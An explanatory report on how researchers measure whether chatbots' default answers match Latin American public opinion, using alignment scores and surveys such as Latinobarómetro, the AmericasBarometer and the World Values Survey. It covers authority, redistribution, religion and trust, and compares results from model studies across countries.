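# Do aligned language models reflect Latin American public values or imported ones?

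## What the question means and how a match is measured

Aligned language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A developer trains a model on a very large body of text, then trains it further to give the answers preferred by the developer or whoever rates them. The chatbots that Latin Americans use were trained mostly on English text, and most of the ratings used to train them came from outside the region. Since about 2023, researchers have asked these models questions from opinion surveys and compared their answers with the public's to see whose values the models reflect.

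A user in Lima might ask a chatbot, in Spanish, whether a strong president may bypass a Congress that blocks everything. Peru has recent experience of this. LAPOP's *Tolerance of Executive “Coups” in Peru* recounts that President Martín Vizcarra dissolved Congress in September 2019 and defended the step as a "democratic solution", while the opposition that controlled Congress called it a coup. On 7 December 2022, President Pedro Castillo attempted a coup. Congress voted to remove him, and his vice president took over within hours, according to the BTI, an index of democracy and governance.

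Peruvians disagree about whether a president may justifiably close Congress and govern without it when the country faces very difficult times. LAPOP, the research group at Vanderbilt University that runs the AmericasBarometer survey, asked them in 2021, and 44.6 percent said yes and 55.4 percent said no, according to its *Spotlight on Tolerance for Executive Coups in Peru*. The World Values Survey (WVS), a repeated survey whose seventh wave covers 66 countries and territories, asks a related question about how good a way of governing it would be to have "a strong leader who does not have to bother with parliament and elections". The four options run from very good (1) to very bad (4). IHSN's catalogue entry, *World Values Survey 2012, Wave 6* (2021), gives a Peruvian mean of 2.39 in 2012 from 1,086 valid answers, slightly to the favourable side of the 2.5 midpoint.

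### Three senses of "reflect"

A chatbot could reflect Peruvian opinion in its default answers, the ones it gives without being told the user's country or identity. A single reply cannot resemble a divided public, so the test is whether many replies split between yes and no in roughly the same proportions as Peruvians do.

A model could also describe local opinion correctly without sharing it, as a foreign political scientist can. If asked whether Peruvians would accept the closing of Congress, the model would answer that somewhat under half would.

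A model could instead answer from a local standpoint on request. If told to reply as a Peruvian would, it would take the positions Peruvians take, for reasons they would recognise. Such instructions are a form of steering, which means changing a model's answers through the prompt, by choosing its language, naming a country or persona, or giving examples.

A model can do well in one sense of "reflect" and worse in another, so how closely it appears to match local opinion depends on which sense the prompt tests. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, put 101 WVS questions to four models in 13 combinations of language and country, including Spanish for Argentina, Colombia and Mexico. They used four prompts. The first was the bare question in the local language, and the second added "Soy de" ("I am from") and the country. The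 third told the model to answer as if it came from that country, and the fourth asked how someone from there would answer. They then measured the distance between each answer and the survey, where 0 is a perfect match. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the average distance was 0.341 with the bare question, 0.336 when the user named a country, 0.313 when the model answered as a local, and 0.270 when it predicted a local's answer. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the last two prompts gave about the same distance.

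A model's answers can differ much more than that from the distribution it describes. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to choose between two options with probabilities of 70 and 30 percent. It chose the likelier option in all 200 separate calls, but when asked to state the distribution, it gave 70 and 30. They also gave the model American personas and repeated each survey question 50 times. For 57 percent of the persona-question pairs, the model gave the same answer every time. A model could therefore report the distribution of Peruvian opinion accurately and still give every user in Lima the same answer.

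A model's values are imported when its default answers lie closer to the opinion of another population, such as that of the United States, than to local opinion. This is narrower than a value gap, which is any systematic difference between a model's answers and those of a stated population. A model can have a value gap with Peru because it resembles Americans or because it resembles no population in particular, and its values are imported only in the first case. The term does not specify how the model acquired those values.

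It also leaves open which view is right. If the chatbot tells the user in Lima that no president may close Congress, that answer may be both imported and better. Wedgwood and colleagues say of their own measure that moving closer to a country's survey answers does not make a model "correct", morally or politically.

### Where a default answer comes from

Developers build a model in stages, and opinions can enter at each one. In the longest stage, the model trains on an enormous collection of web pages, books and other writing, learning to predict the next fragment of text. The result is a base model. Given a question about strong leaders, a base model continues the text roughly as people have continued similar text before. Its answers therefore reflect the mix of opinions in its training text, which differs from the mix in any electorate because people who write a lot online, and in English,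 are overrepresented.

Next, developers use requests paired with good replies, written by people or other models, to train the model to reply similarly. The model then behaves like an assistant instead of simply continuing a page of text.

In preference training, which comes next, the model produces two or more answers to the same request, a person or another model picks the better one, and training makes answers like the chosen one more probable. The raters' views matter even if nobody asks them about presidents and congresses, because a rater who finds one reply more sensible than another is often applying a value. Some developers add a round of training on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics.

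In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) compared nine models with 60 demographic groups in the United States. The OpenAI models with further training were closest to liberal, well-educated, high-income Americans. This profile was consistent with what OpenAI had published about the raters of InstructGPT, an early model of this type. The raters may have influenced the models' opinions, but the researchers declined to conclude that they had, because OpenAI had not disclosed the data and raters behind its commercial systems. The same caution still applies to most commercial models, so a resemblance and its cause need separate evidence.

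### The alignment score

A mean such as Peru's 2.39 could come from a public whose answers cluster around the middle of the scale or from one split between its ends. Researchers therefore compare whole response distributions, meaning the share of the public's or a model's answers that falls on each option.

For people, the shares come from counting survey answers, with weights that correct for who took part. For a model, there are several methods, and they measure different things. One can read off the probability that the model assigns to each option letter just before it answers, or ask the question many times and count the answers. Both methods measure what the model answers. One can also ask the model to write down percentages, which measures what it can describe. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, asked three models to predict national opinion on WVS questions and found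 that, on 37 percent of the questions, the option with the highest written percentage differed from the one the model would choose.

To turn two distributions into one number, Santurkar and colleagues introduced the alignment score. (The name has little to do with "aligned" in "aligned model": a model that behaves exactly as its developer wishes can score badly against Peru.) Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, later applied it to all 66 countries and territories in the WVS. For a question with N ordered options,

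alignment score = 1 − W / (N − 1)

where W is the Wasserstein distance, the least amount of moving that turns one distribution into the other. Moving one percent of the answers by one option costs 0.01, and moving them by two options costs 0.02. The largest possible distance is N − 1, when everyone stands at one end and the model at the other, so the score runs from 0 to 1. For a whole questionnaire, researchers average the scores of the questions.

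The measure counts steps because survey options have an order. Suppose everyone answers "a great deal". A model that always answers "a fair amount" is nearly right, and one that always answers "not at all" is as wrong as possible, but a measure that only checks whether the options match would give both the same score. Refusals have no place in the order, so Santurkar and colleagues left them out and compared them separately. Leaving them out can matter, because under some of Wedgwood and colleagues' prompts Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gave no usable answer to about a fifth of the questions.

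An example with made-up figures for the question about a strong leader shows how the score works.

| | Very good | Fairly good | Fairly bad | Very bad | Alignment score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5% | 20% | 35% | 40% | |
| Model A | 10% | 45% | 35% | 10% | 0.783 |
| Model B | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.767 |
| Even split | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.800 |

The quickest way to find W is to add up the shares from the left and compare the running totals. After the first three options, the totals are 5, 25 and 60 percent for the people and 10, 55 and 90 percent for model A. The differences are 5, 30 and 30 points, which sum to 65, so W is 0.65. Dividing W by three and subtracting the result from one gives a score of 0.783. Model B's running totals are 0, 0 and 100 percent, which differ from the people's by 5, 25 and 40 points, so W is 0.70 and the score is 0.767.

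Both models score respectably, and their scores differ by less than 0.02, but they have different faults. Three quarters of these people think a strong leader is a bad way to govern, while 55 percent of model A's answers call it good. Model B agrees with the majority, and its average position (3.0 on the four-point scale) is close to the people's 3.1. But none of its answers favour such a leader, as a quarter of the people do, or call the idea very bad, as 40 percent do. A model can therefore score high despite a shifted opinion or a missing spread of opinion, and the score alone doesn't show which fault it has.

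The scale also makes poor matches look better than they are. The worst possible answer to this item, always choosing "very good", still scores 0.30. The even split, which uses no information about anyone's views, scores higher than both models.

Model B only slightly exaggerates how real models behave. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that on a ten-point religiosity item, the answers of middle-aged American men spread widely over the scale, with 37 percent at the top value, while the model put 90 percent of its probability on 5. Averaging over a questionnaire also loses information. Liu and colleagues used 144 questions in their 2025 study, so a model could do badly on the few about strong leaders and the overall score would barely change.

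### A score needs something to stand next to

A score of 0.85 does not by itself show a good match, so it needs a baseline. The simplest is an even split, which gives every answer option the same share. *Speak vs. Know* reports that the even split's own score varies by country: 0.800 with the United States, 0.750 with Myanmar and 0.863 with Mongolia, where opinion is spread almost evenly over the options. One open model, OLMo-3.1-32B, scored almost the same with the United States (0.892) as with Mongolia (0.888), but it beat the even split by 0.092 for the United States and by only 0.025 for Mongolia. The smaller gain is weak evidence that the model had learned anything about Mongolia.

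Aligned models do not always come closer to people's real answers than an even split does. In *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026), three aligned models answered 59 economic questions as individual Americans. Averaged over the general public and six groups within it, two of the models were farther from the real answers than an even split, and the third was barely closer.

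Comparisons with other human populations are more informative, and the claim that values are imported requires them. If people in a second country answer the invented item 10, 40, 35 and 15 percent, model A scores 0.967 with them and 0.783 with the home public, so its opinion on this item is imported. The two publics score 0.817 with each other, so the second country's answers would have represented the home public better than model A does. Model B scores 0.750 with the second country and 0.767 with the home public. It matches both poorly, and these scores are no evidence that its opinion is imported.

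When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 for percentages without naming any country, its answers scored 0.927 with the United States, the best match among the 66 countries, and 0.849 with Peru, which came 40th. If every question had four options, matching Peru would mean moving about 45 of every 100 answers by one step, against 22 for the United States. That is a sizeable difference. But because the prompt asked the model to go by its understanding of how "humans" may respond, the figures suggest that GPT-4.1 describes people in general as similar to Americans, and they are not strictly its default answers.

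Comparisons among people also help readers judge the size of a gap. Santurkar and colleagues found that most of their models matched American opinion about as well as Democrats and Republicans match each other on climate change. They also found that all 60 of the groups they studied were closer to the national distribution than any model was.

A stricter test is whether a model matches a country better than the average of all countries does, because a model that had learned only what people everywhere tend to say would do no better than that average. In the 2025 study by Liu and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, scored 0.897 with the United States and 0.895 with Chile. The average of 66 countries and territories matched the United States about as well as the model did, but it matched Chile better, so Chileans would have been better represented by that average than by the model.

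## What Latin Americans tell surveys about authority, redistribution, religion and trust

Every score of this kind compares a model's answers with survey results, so it can be no better than the survey. Most of what researchers know about public values in Latin America comes from three repeated surveys, which differ in question wording, countries covered and how recent they are.

### Three surveys and the people they miss

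Latinobarómetro, a polling organisation based in Chile, has surveyed the region for 30 years. For its newest round, it interviewed 19,207 people face to face in 17 countries between 7 May and 17 June 2026, according to Infobae's *El apoyo a la democracia se recupera en América Latina* (2026). It has traditionally left out Cuba and Haiti, and it does not poll people in the United States. Researchers can use its figures to check whether a model's answers differ from those of Argentines, but they need another survey to tell whether the answers are closer to those of Americans.

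The AmericasBarometer covers both sides of that comparison. Its 2026 round included 25,282 interviews in 21 national surveys, covering the United States, Canada and, for the first time, Cuba, according to Toler (2026), *New AmericasBarometer report finds modest but widespread recovery in support for democracy*. LAPOP Lab uses probability samples that give every resident of voting age a chance of selection. Americans and Canadians answer online, according to the Center for Global Democracy's *About the AmericasBarometer*, while most Latin Americans answer an interviewer. People may be more willing to give unpopular answers online than to an interviewer, so small differences between the two groups deserve caution.

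The WVS asks the widest range of questions about values, and several of the model studies described above rely on it. Its data are also the oldest of the three surveys, since fieldwork for its seventh wave ran from 2017 to 2022. That wave covered Argentina, Bolivia, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Ecuador, Guatemala, Mexico, Nicaragua, Peru, Puerto Rico, Uruguay and Venezuela. It did not cover Costa Rica, Cuba, the Dominican Republic, El Salvador, Haiti, Honduras, Panama or Paraguay, so a study built on it cannot compare a model's answers with those of people in these eight countries.

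Even in the places a survey covers, it misses people who speak none of its interview languages. LAPOP Lab's *AmericasBarometer 2025/26 Master Questionnaire* (2025) lists Quechua, Aymara, Haitian Creole and a mixed Spanish and Guaraní version among its interview languages. It lists no Mayan language, although national teams can add languages. Unless the Guatemalan team adds K'iche', people who speak only that language cannot take part, and the results for Guatemala lean towards Spanish speakers.

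Even when members of a small group take part in a survey, there may be too few of them to describe the group. The Peruvian sample for 2025 had 1,048 people and a margin of error of about three points, according to Instituto de Estudios Peruanos' *Barómetro de las Américas 2025/26 Perú* (2026). If 100 of them spoke Quechua at home, the margin for that group would be about ten points. The sample also averages 48 people in each of 22 departments, which is too few to compare most departments with one another.

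### Authority

Both regional surveys measure whether people prefer democracy, but their results differ. Latinobarómetro respondents choose among three statements: that democracy is "preferable to any other form of government", that an authoritarian government can sometimes be preferable, and that the type of government makes no difference to people like them. Infobae reports that 52 percent chose the first in 2026, ranging from 35 percent in Guatemala to 73 percent in Argentina. The regional share was also 52 percent in 2024, up four points, a rise that Latinobarómetro's *La democracia resiliente* (2024) called a surprise. It remains well below the 63 percent that Murayama (2026), in *Latinobarómetro*, gives for 2010.

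AmericasBarometer interviewers ask people how much they agree that "Democracy may have problems, but it is better than any other form of government," on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Answers from 5 to 7 count as support. In 2026, 65 percent of Latin Americans supported democracy on this measure, up six points from 2023, according to *Support for Democracy—but also Strongmen—Is Rising in Latin America* (2026), an Americas Quarterly article by the survey's director, Noam Lupu. In the 2023 round, support was highest in Uruguay, at 75 percent, while Guatemala had the lowest support in Latin America, at 48 percent, according to *Pulse of Democracy* (Lupu, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2023).

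The two regional figures for 2026 are 13 points apart. The surveys cover slightly different countries, but the wording probably accounts for much of the gap, because people tend to agree with a reasonable statement read aloud, whereas Latinobarómetro offers them alternatives. Brazil shows how much the choice of survey can matter. Its 64 percent in the 2023 AmericasBarometer was above the regional average, but its 41 percent in Latinobarómetro's 2026 round was second from last. Opinion may have changed between those dates, but anyone comparing a model with "Brazilian support for democracy" has to give the model the same wording and options that Brazilians heard.

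Many people who support democracy would also loosen the limits on those in power. In Latinobarómetro's 2026 round, 52 percent of Latin Americans said they would accept an undemocratic government if it solved their problems. Acento's *Latinobarómetro 2026* (2026) reports a figure of 61 percent for the Dominican Republic. Yet 70 percent of Dominicans said that there can be no democracy without elections, so at least 31 percent must have said both. 69 percent thought that "un poco de mano dura" (a little iron-fisted rule) does no harm in a government.

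The 2026 AmericasBarometer included seven questions about democratic norms, such as whether a government should be able to censor media that criticise it too much, and whether a president may ignore judges' decisions he or she considers unfair. Lupu writes in Americas Quarterly that support for "democracy" had virtually no correlation with the answers. More than 60 percent of people in El Salvador, the Dominican Republic, Honduras and Guatemala fell in the upper half of a scale of "illiberal majoritarianism", meaning approval of an elected president who governs without obstruction from courts, opposition or minorities. Across the region, people high on the scale were more likely than others to say they support democracy. Support for democracy went together with support for civil liberties and the separation of powers only in Chile, Argentina and Uruguay.

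A chatbot that defends courts and legislatures whenever it defends democracy is linking the two in a way that is typical of three countries and unusual in the others. The WVS would be poorly suited to detecting this because its seventh wave did not cover three of the four countries where the opposite view is strongest.

Peru, the example in the previous section, is far from typical on the AmericasBarometer's question about whether a president would be justified in closing Congress in very difficult times. In Peru, 47 percent said yes in late 2025. In the rest of Latin America, 25 percent said yes in 2023, down from 29 percent in 2021. LAPOP Lab's *Tolerance for Executive Coups, 2021* shows that fewer than half of the public said yes that year in 17 of 18 countries, and that Uruguayans were the least likely to.

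The Peruvian figure has also changed a lot, from 27 percent in 2010 to 59 percent in 2018/19 and 44 percent in 2023, so a model that matched one round exactly could be well off by the next. The master questionnaire assigns this question to a random half of the sample. If the Peruvian team followed that design, the 47 percent figure comes from about 520 people and has a margin of error of more than four points, so the rise since 2023 may be chance.

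The WVS asks about authority more generally. Respondents say whether "greater respect for authority", one of several possible changes in people's way of life, would be a good thing, a bad thing or something they wouldn't mind. Their answers help place a country on the first Inglehart–Welzel dimension, which runs from traditional to secular-rational values. The question doesn't specify whose authority, so a person could welcome more respect for parents or teachers and still oppose a president who closes Congress.

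### Redistribution

AmericasBarometer interviewers ask people how far they agree, again from 1 to 7, that their government should adopt "strong policies to reduce income inequality" between rich and poor. In Peru, 65 percent agreed in late 2025, down from 81 percent in 2008, and 18 percent disagreed, according to Instituto de Estudios Peruanos. Interviewers also ask how far people agree that the state, instead of the private sector, should own the country's most important companies and industries. In Peru, 36 percent agreed in 2025, down from 55 percent in 2008.

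Most Peruvians therefore want the state to narrow the gap between rich and poor, but most do not endorse state ownership. A model could match them on one question but not the other. In its United States survey, LAPOP Lab asks about inequality but not about state ownership, so its data cannot show whether a model's answer on ownership is closer to Americans' views than to Peruvians'.

In the WVS, people place themselves on a ten-point scale between the view that "incomes should be made more equal" and the view that there should be greater incentives for individual effort. They use a similar scale to say whether the government or individuals should take more responsibility for seeing that everyone is provided for. Unlike the AmericasBarometer statement about inequality, these items present equality and public provision as alternatives to something else that people value. A Peruvian who strongly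 agrees with the AmericasBarometer statement could therefore reasonably choose a point near the middle of both WVS scales.

What people want from the state is also separate from what they think it does. In Latinobarómetro's 2026 round, 26 percent of Latin Americans said that the state had done a lot or something for them, and 73 percent took the opposite view, up from 63 percent in 2011. The share who said the state had helped them was highest in El Salvador, at 52 percent, and lowest in Panama and Guatemala, at 14 percent each. Falco (2026), in *Latinobarómetro*, reports that even in Uruguay 75 percent of people do not trust how the state spends tax money. A person may want less inequality and doubt that this state would bring it about. Similarly, Latinobarómetro has long asked how fair the distribution of income is, but people who call it unfair are judging the country without saying who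 should correct it.

AmericasBarometer asks people to choose between a political system that guarantees income and basic services and one that guarantees fair elections. In the 2026 round, 84 percent of Haitians and 77 percent of Peruvians chose elections. The United States (46 percent) and Canada (35 percent) had the lowest shares among 20 countries, Lupu reports, and majorities of both Democrats and Republicans preferred the guaranteed income. The web format may have made it easier to choose the income option, but it is unlikely to explain the 31-point gap between Peru and the United States. On this question, a model with imported American values would select elections less often than Peruvians do.

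The result depends on the alternative offered. When Peruvians had to choose between fair elections and low crime, the share choosing elections fell to 54 percent. Given a choice between freedom of expression and low crime, 67 percent chose low crime. In the same survey, Peruvians named security as the country's most serious problem by a wide margin.

### Religion

The AmericasBarometer's main question about religion is "How important is religion in your life?" About two-thirds of Latin Americans answered "very important" in 2026, and the share has held steady since 2010 (Scanlon 2026, *Notre Dame-Vanderbilt report*). In Peru, the share rose from 53 percent in 2010 to 61 percent in late 2025.

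Religious affiliation has changed much more. Pew Research Center's *Religion in Latin America* (2014) covered 18 countries and Puerto Rico and found that 84 percent of adults had grown up Catholic but only 69 percent still were. Another 19 percent were Protestant and 8 percent had no affiliation. Pew's *Catholicism Has Declined in Latin America Over the Past Decade* (2026) reports on surveys conducted ten years later in six of the region's most populous countries. The Catholic share had fallen in several of them and the share without affiliation had grown, but belief in God remained high. An article in National Catholic Reporter describes the same pattern in two decades of AmericasBarometer data from more than 220,000 people in 17 countries. Fewer people identify with a religion or attend services, but personal faith remains strong.

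Latin Americans who leave the church often keep their faith, so "no religion" means something different there than it does in much of Europe. The region appears to be becoming secular if measured by affiliation alone, but hardly changing if measured by how important people say religion is. The WVS also asks respondents how important God is in their lives, on a scale from 1 to 10.

Faith also doesn't reliably predict opinion on moral questions. Support for same-sex marriage was still rising in the region in 2023, according to Lupu and colleagues, over a period when the importance of religion stayed level. The WVS asks whether abortion can be justified, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The answer counts towards a scale from traditional to secular-rational values, as do answers on the importance of God and respect for authority. A country can score in the middle because its people are moderate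 on all three questions, or because they are devout but permissive about abortion. Researchers have to look at the separate questions to tell which of these a model resembles.

### Trust

Only a minority of Latin Americans trust their national congress or elections. On the AmericasBarometer's seven-point scale, where answers from 5 to 7 count as trust, 33 percent of people outside Peru trusted their congress in 2023. In Peru, only 7 percent did in late 2025, and 53 percent chose the lowest point on the scale. Outside Peru, 39 percent trusted elections in 2023, compared with 17 percent in Peru in 2025.

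The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, ran its own survey of about 2,000 adults in each of ten Latin American and Caribbean countries. OECD's *Trends and drivers of trust in Latin America and the Caribbean* (2025) reports that 37 percent had high or moderately high trust in local government, 35 percent in the national government, 32 percent in the civil service and 27 percent in the legislature. Political parties ranked lowest, and the police and armed forces were among the most trusted institutions, according to The Rio Times' *Why Latin Americans Are Losing Faith In Institutions*. High trust in the armed forces and low trust in the legislature fit the views on authority described above, although neither survey shows that one causes the other.

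Trust in other people depends heavily on which people the question mentions. In AmericasBarometer surveys, 58 percent of Latin Americans outside Peru called people in their own community very or somewhat trustworthy in 2023, and 41 percent of Peruvians did in 2025. The WVS question is whether most people can be trusted or whether one needs to be very careful in dealing with them. Far fewer Latin Americans express trust on this question, which concerns strangers and offers caution as the alternative.

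Trust can also shift quickly. A decade ago, 62 percent of people in the region trusted the United States government and 57 percent trusted China's. In 2026, 40 percent trusted the United States government and 51 percent trusted China's. In Mexico, the figures were 23 percent for the United States and 55 percent for China. Someone who relied on the older survey would be wrong about which government the region trusts more.

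### Disagreement inside countries

Regional and national figures don't show the large differences between groups. In the 2026 AmericasBarometer data that Scanlon reports, for example, the generations differ widely on religion.

| Affiliation | Aged 66 and over | Under 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Catholic | 67% | 45% |
| Evangelical | 17% | 25% |
| None | 12% | 24% |
| Other (remainder) | 4% | 6% |

Of every 100 people in the older group, 22 would have to change their affiliation to match the younger group's distribution, counting every change equally because the categories have no order. Differences between countries may explain some of this gap, because Central American populations are both younger and more evangelical than those further south. Even so, a model that described "a Latin American" as Catholic would be correct for two-thirds of the oldest adults but fewer than half of the youngest.

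In the OECD survey, 66 percent of those who felt that people like them can influence decisions trusted the national government, against 21 percent of those who felt ignored. This 45-point gap is larger than the 38-point gap between Argentina and Guatemala in support for democracy. However, it compares two attitudes, and people may feel heard because they already trust the government, so trust would probably differ less between demographic groups.

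Support for democracy in 2023 was higher among older, wealthier and more educated people, according to Lupu and colleagues. LAPOP Lab's *The Pulse of Democracy in the Americas* (2023) describes today's young adults as more committed to democracy than earlier generations. Both can be true because people tend to become more supportive as they age, and today's young adults started from a higher level than their parents did at the same age. A model told to answer as a 20-year-old could therefore be wrong if it had learned from the answers of 20-year-olds in an earlier generation.

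Peruvians moved apart ideologically between 2014 and 2025, but their average position barely changed. Instituto de Estudios Peruanos groups people's positions on a left to right scale into five blocks. Over that period, the share in the centre fell from 48 to 37 percent, while the combined share at the two extremes grew from 15 to 24 percent. If the blocks are numbered from 1 to 5, the average moved only from 3.03 to 2.95. A model that always chose the centre would have nearly matched the average in both years but missed the growing division. Methods for avoiding this flattening come later in the report.

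Opinion on democracy varies much more within Latin American countries than between them. For a question with two possible answers, the spread of opinion is p(1 − p), where p is the share giving one of them. If every country has equal weight, the regional spread splits exactly into two parts:

regional spread = average spread inside countries + average squared distance of the countries from the regional share

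In Latinobarómetro's 2026 round, differences between countries account for about 4 or 5 percent of the variance in support for democracy, and disagreement among people in the same country accounts for the rest. Even in Argentina, where opinion was most united, more than a quarter did not choose democracy. Regional support was 52 percent, so the total variance is 0.52 × 0.48, or 0.250. Infobae and Acento together give figures for ten of the 17 countries, including the highest and lowest, and the squared distances of those ten from 0.52 average 0.016. The other seven lie between 43 and 63 percent, so the average for all 17, which is the variance between countries, is between 0.009 and 0.013.

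Nationality still matters despite the small share, because the majority view differs between countries. On a question with two answers, the alignment score is one minus the difference between the two groups' shares giving the same answer. Argentines and Guatemalans score 0.62 with each other. A model that exactly reproduced the regional split of 52 to 48 would score 0.79 with Argentina and 0.83 with Guatemala. Latinobarómetro's 2026 report questions whether it makes sense to speak of democracy in Latin America as a single phenomenon. *AMLAT Radar 2026* (González, Hirst and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar view, based on a late-2025 survey of ten countries in which support for democracy and human rights persisted but national trends diverged.

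A single Latin American distribution is defensible for the narrow purpose of testing whether a model's answers are closer to the region's than to those of the United States. It would be a poor target for a chatbot's answers, because they would show more support for democracy than Guatemalans express and less than Argentines do.

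## How closely models' answers to whole questionnaires match each country

Opinion differs so much between Latin American countries that researchers have to compare a model with each country separately. They usually give the model a long survey without naming any country, then score how closely its answers match those of each country's public.

### From American polls to global surveys

Later studies followed the method that Santurkar and colleagues used in 2023 with 1,498 questions from 15 Pew Research Center polls of Americans. For each question, they measured the probability a model gave each option. One OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, typically put more than 99 percent of its probability on a single option, even where Americans were divided. The researchers called their questions a probe and advised developers against simply training for a higher score, since exact agreement with the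 public may not be desirable. They also left open whether models would express the same opinions in ordinary conversation as in multiple-choice answers.

*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to other countries. It used 2,556 questions, 353 from the WVS and the rest from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys, to test one Anthropic model trained mainly on English text and ratings by North Americans. The model's default answers were most similar to opinion in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

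Even the most similar countries could differ widely from the model on a single question. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important, the model gave a strong economy a probability of 1.35 percent, while 41 percent of Americans and 83 percent of Russians chose it. Developers have long since replaced the models in both studies, but later researchers kept the studies' basic design.

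### Sixty-six countries

The most complete results for Latin America come from the 2025 study by Liu and colleagues. They kept 144 opinion questions from the 259 questions in the seventh wave of the WVS and put them in English to eight models, the newest being GPT-5. In each prompt, they showed the model five sample questions with percentages, to fix the format, and then asked it to give percentages for the options of a new question. They computed an alignment score between these percentages and the survey answers of each of the 66 countries and territories.

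GPT-5 had the highest average score, 0.862. The models generally scored high with the United States, Canada, Chile, Thailand, Slovakia and Mongolia, and low with Bangladesh, Myanmar, Libya and Egypt. DeepSeek-R1's lowest score was 0.786, with Egypt. The paper lists every model's score for ten countries, four of them in Latin America. Six of the ten appear below.

| Country | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-5 | Average of eight models |
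|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | 0.857 | 0.905 | 0.881 |
| Uruguay | 0.832 | 0.889 | 0.863 |
| Argentina | 0.831 | 0.894 | 0.860 |
| Brazil | 0.829 | 0.883 | 0.854 |
| Germany | 0.799 | 0.883 | 0.841 |
| China | 0.782 | 0.835 | 0.812 |

All eight models matched Chile best of the ten countries. On average, the four Latin American countries also scored above Germany, Japan and South Korea, so the models don't simply match rich countries and fail the rest. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, scored almost 0.9 with Chile and 0.817 with China, which shows that models don't always best match the country that built them.

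GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 also matched recent opinion better than older opinion. Liu and colleagues compared the models' answers with responses to 75 questions that the WVS asked in 2005–2009, 2010–2014 and 2017–2022, and both models came closest to the latest wave. For GPT-5, the comparison covered six places, including Argentina and Uruguay. The researchers chose these places using data from the latest wave, which may have biased the result towards it. Even answers that matched that wave perfectly could be out of date where opinion changes as quickly as it does in Peru.

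### Why Chile's high score is not a close match

DeepSeek-R1's nearly equal match scores for Chile and the United States are misleading, because the average answers of all respondents matched Chile better than the model's answers did.

A hypothetical two-option question shows how equal scores can arise. Suppose that 50 percent of Chileans, 52 percent of people worldwide and 70 percent of Americans agree with a statement, and a model puts the figure at 60 percent. The model scores 0.90 with both countries. The worldwide figure scores 0.98 with Chile and 0.82 with the United States. Compared with that figure, the model is closer to Americans and further from Chileans, even though its two scores are equal. Almost any model that describes people in general will score fairly well with Chile, because Chilean opinion is near the worldwide average.

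Other results in the study support this explanation. DeepSeek-R1 matched its top six countries almost equally well, although those countries differ from one another. Liu and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had captured an average view across countries and was not very sensitive to any particular one.

They also listed, for five of the models, the countries where the model's score was within 0.02 of the score for the average of all respondents. DeepSeek-R1's list includes the United States but not Chile, so the average beat the model in Chile by at least 0.02, which is about eight times the difference between the model's American and Chilean scores.

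Uruguay and Argentina are the only Latin American countries that any model represented better than the average of everyone surveyed would have. Qwen2.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5 did so for Uruguay, and GPT-5 also did so for Argentina. Aya-23, GPT-3.5 Turbo and DeepSeek-V3 did not beat the average for any country.

The researchers compared how well DeepSeek-R1 and a North American regional average matched each country's answers. The model matched Canada better than the average did and the United States about as well, but it matched Mexico, Guatemala and Puerto Rico worse. The average is a demanding baseline because each country's own answers make up a good part of it, but this is equally true for Canada, where the model matched better. DeepSeek-R1's answers therefore lean towards Canada and the United States, the two richest countries in the region, which are both mostly English-speaking.

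### Describing people and answering for oneself

Liu and colleagues (2025) asked models how "humans may respond", so the average of all respondents is close to the correct answer as well as a baseline. If a model matches Chile and Mexico less closely than that average does, it represents humans inaccurately, with answers tilted towards the United States and Canada.

The scores therefore test how a model describes people more than what it would answer itself. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu and colleagues ranked 66 countries by how closely each of six models matched them. Chile ranked between second and seventh when they used the percentages the models wrote. When they mixed in the probabilities that govern the models' actual choices, Chile fell for all six, to between fourth and fifteenth. Some of Chile's apparent closeness therefore comes from how the models describe people rather than from their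 own answers.

Wedgwood and colleagues did collect the models' own answers, one for each question. When the four models were given only the question, in the local language, their average distances from the survey ranged from 0.319 to 0.348. Subtracting these from one gives scores of about 0.65 to 0.68, far below the 0.862 that GPT-5 achieved by writing down percentages. The two studies used different questions and countries, but much of the difference arises because a single answer can't match a divided public. If a public splits evenly over four options, for example, no single answer can score above 0.667. A low score based on single answers therefore doesn't show that the model leans towards another country.

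The choice of questions also limits what the 2025 scores cover. Liu and colleagues removed questions about personal experience, questions of fact, and questions that interviewers adapt to the country. The removed questions include an adapted one about confidence in churches and another about the risk, in "this country", of being held accountable for bribery. They also dropped the list from which people choose the qualities that children should learn. Wedgwood and colleagues kept that list and counted it towards both religiosity and traditional authority.

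The researchers had good reason to omit these questions, since a local term would have revealed which country they had in mind, and a model has no nationality from which to judge corruption in "this country". But the omissions give the church and corruption less weight in the overall score, and Latin Americans may well differ from Americans on both. A country's score on the full questionnaire could be higher or lower, and a high score on the remaining 144 questions is no evidence of a match on the missing ones.

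### An early test in Argentina

For *Algorithmic Biases and Social Representation in Generative Language Models (LLM)*, the Argentine research organisation Fundar asked three early chatbots to choose their own answers to 78 questions from the 2020 Latinobarómetro, a Latin American survey. The chatbots were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, Cohere's Command-nightly and Google's Bard, the forerunner of Gemini. Fundar then looked for the kinds of Argentines whose answers were most like each chatbot's.

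GPT-3.5 Turbo did not answer 53 of the 78 questions (68 percent), and Cohere's model did not answer 50 (64 percent). Bard left only 11 unanswered (14 percent). Fundar attributed the difference to how far each developer had tried to stop its model from giving opinions. Because the profile of GPT-3.5 Turbo rests on 25 questions and Bard's on 67, the two are hard to compare.

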